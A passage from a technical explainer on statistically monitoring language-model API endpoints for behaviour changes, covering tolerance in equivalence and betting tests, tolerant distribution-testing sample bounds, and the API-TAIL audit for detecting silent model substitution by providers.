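The last row is an example of an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, whereas an ordinary test's null hypothesis is that there is no difference. If the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance, the monitor can conclude at the 5% level that any change is too small to matter. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference doesn't justify that conclusion, as the first row shows. When the true refusal rate stays at 3%, an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.5 points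 needs about 20,000 responses per batch for 80% power. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, it needs about 500,000.

Richter and colleagues built their tolerance into the bets. Dividing by e^ε slightly reduces the return on every prompt, so the bets are profitable only if the change is large enough. They measure the size of a change by the largest average gap the network could find between the two sets of scores.

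To choose a tolerance, the researchers looked at changes they considered acceptable. Using different sampling settings for Llama 3 8B gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test always detected five versions that had become more toxic after the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and describing code. At a high enough tolerance, the test stopped detecting these versions.

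If the tolerance is set to the size of a change considered acceptable, and that change has a large effect, the test can miss other large differences. For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the effect of adding examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 70B that effect was large, raising the average score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 0.079 to 0.121. With this tolerance, the test found no difference between the original Llama set-up and a different model, Aya 23 35B, which scored 0.123.

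The fee can also keep the test from detecting a change larger than the tolerance. Their proof that the test eventually detects such a change assumes that the bets remain profitable after the fee, which isn't always true. In the matched-prompts example, 0.9% of prompts become refusals and 0.3% stop being refusals, so the distance is about 0.006. But even the best possible bets increase the logarithm of the wealth by only 0.0016 per prompt on average, because the losing bets wipe out much of the gain. With a tolerance of 0.003, half the actual change, the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never raise an alarm.

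### The price of tolerance with many categories

Tolerating small differences takes little more than a confidence interval when the list of labels is short, but it can require much larger batches when the list is long. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, studied tests that must accept any L1 distance up to ε₁ and report any distance of at least ε₂. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the required batch size is proportional to k/log k for k categories, a result they credit to earlier work by Valiant and Valiant. The batch size therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of categories.

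Canonne and colleagues worked out what happens in between. For two unknown distributions, tolerance adds a term to the usual closeness-testing rate:

k × max( ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)² )

Their method achieves this rate, and they prove that no test can improve on the added term by more than a factor of log k. The table gives both limits for Llama 3's 128,256 first tokens, with constants omitted:

| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Detecting ε₂ = 0.5 | Detecting ε₂ = 0.1 |
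|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,410 | 54,800 |
| 0.001 | 6,450–6,920 | 55,900–67,600 |
| 0.01 | 6,850–11,500 | 65,700–183,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,590–32,100 | 327,000–3.3 million |
| 0.25 | 17,300–135,000 | not possible |

A very small tolerance therefore barely increases the number of samples needed. The researchers were surprised that the increase depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than on the ratio of the two distances, ε₁/ε₂. Tolerating half of the distance to be detected requires far more additional samples when ε₂ = 0.1 than when ε₂ = 0.5.

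A tolerant test needs many responses because a harmless change can produce a stronger signal than a serious one. Suppose one common token loses 2.5 percentage points of probability to another, an L1 distance of 0.05. The squared Euclidean distance, which tests based on matching pairs estimate, is then 0.00125. If a change with an L1 distance of 0.5 is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, the squared distance is about 640 times smaller. An exact test can flag both changes, but a tolerant test must flag only the second. Canonne and colleagues use a statistic similar to Z but divide each term by an estimate of how much that category changed, so that a few large differences can't dominate. They compute the estimate from separate responses, and most categories in a sparse table have too few of these for it to be accurate.

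### Treating ordinary settings as no change

A monitor can also define tolerance as a list of acceptable causes. *API-TAIL* does this for open-weight models, where the auditor can run a trusted copy. Its aim is to detect a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model, without accusing providers that merely use different settings. The pool of legitimate settings has 16 to 19 entries for each experiment, including different temperatures, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and weights stored at lower precision. The test works as follows:

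1. Calculate how surprising each response is to the trusted copy. Subtract the amount expected at a given temperature and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Find the one temperature at which these scores add up to roughly zero over the whole batch. This removes shifts that affect every response.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold. For each setting in the pool, simulate honest batches and find the count that only 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

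The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. With 200 requests, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. In simulations where a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. The previous Qwen release was the hardest substitute to detect. In one set-up with long answers, the test detected it no more than 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. The honest responses in these simulations came from a local copy at default settings, so power may differ for providers that use other settings.

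Whether the test flags an endpoint depends largely on the choice of pool. When the researchers removed the penalties from the pool, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers, because that endpoint applies a penalty. With the penalties included, the figure was 3.5%. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Some customers would consider that prompt legitimate, and others would object to the low-precision weights that the pool allows, so they would need different pools.

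*API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, but someone monitoring a closed model can use the same idea. They can collect reference batches at different times of day and under different acceptable settings, then raise an alarm only if the new batch differs too much from every one of them.

### After an alarm

An alarm justifies a follow-up measurement, but it doesn't establish that the change is harmful or what caused it. Parasail's alarm came from a hardware switch, and the repeated alarms at DeepInfra don't mean that DeepInfra kept replacing the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints* cautions that a provider may send requests to a mix of machines, which would make an endpoint always somewhat unstable.

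The follow-up should use new responses, because the data that triggered an alarm tend to exaggerate the change. In the worked example, 85% of the flips were new refusals. With that betting rule, the observed share of new refusals will be above 75% at any alarm before the 24th flip, even if the true share is exactly 75%. A fresh batch doesn't have this bias, and the monitor can also use it to measure what matters to users, such as refusals or errors in code, against a tolerance chosen beforehand.

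If a language model scored the responses, the monitor should first rule out a change in that judge. To find a cause on the provider's side, the monitor usually has to ask the provider. If the follow-up shows that the behaviours of interest are still within tolerance, the monitor can keep using the model but should collect a new reference batch, because comparisons with the old one will set off another alarm over the same harmless difference.
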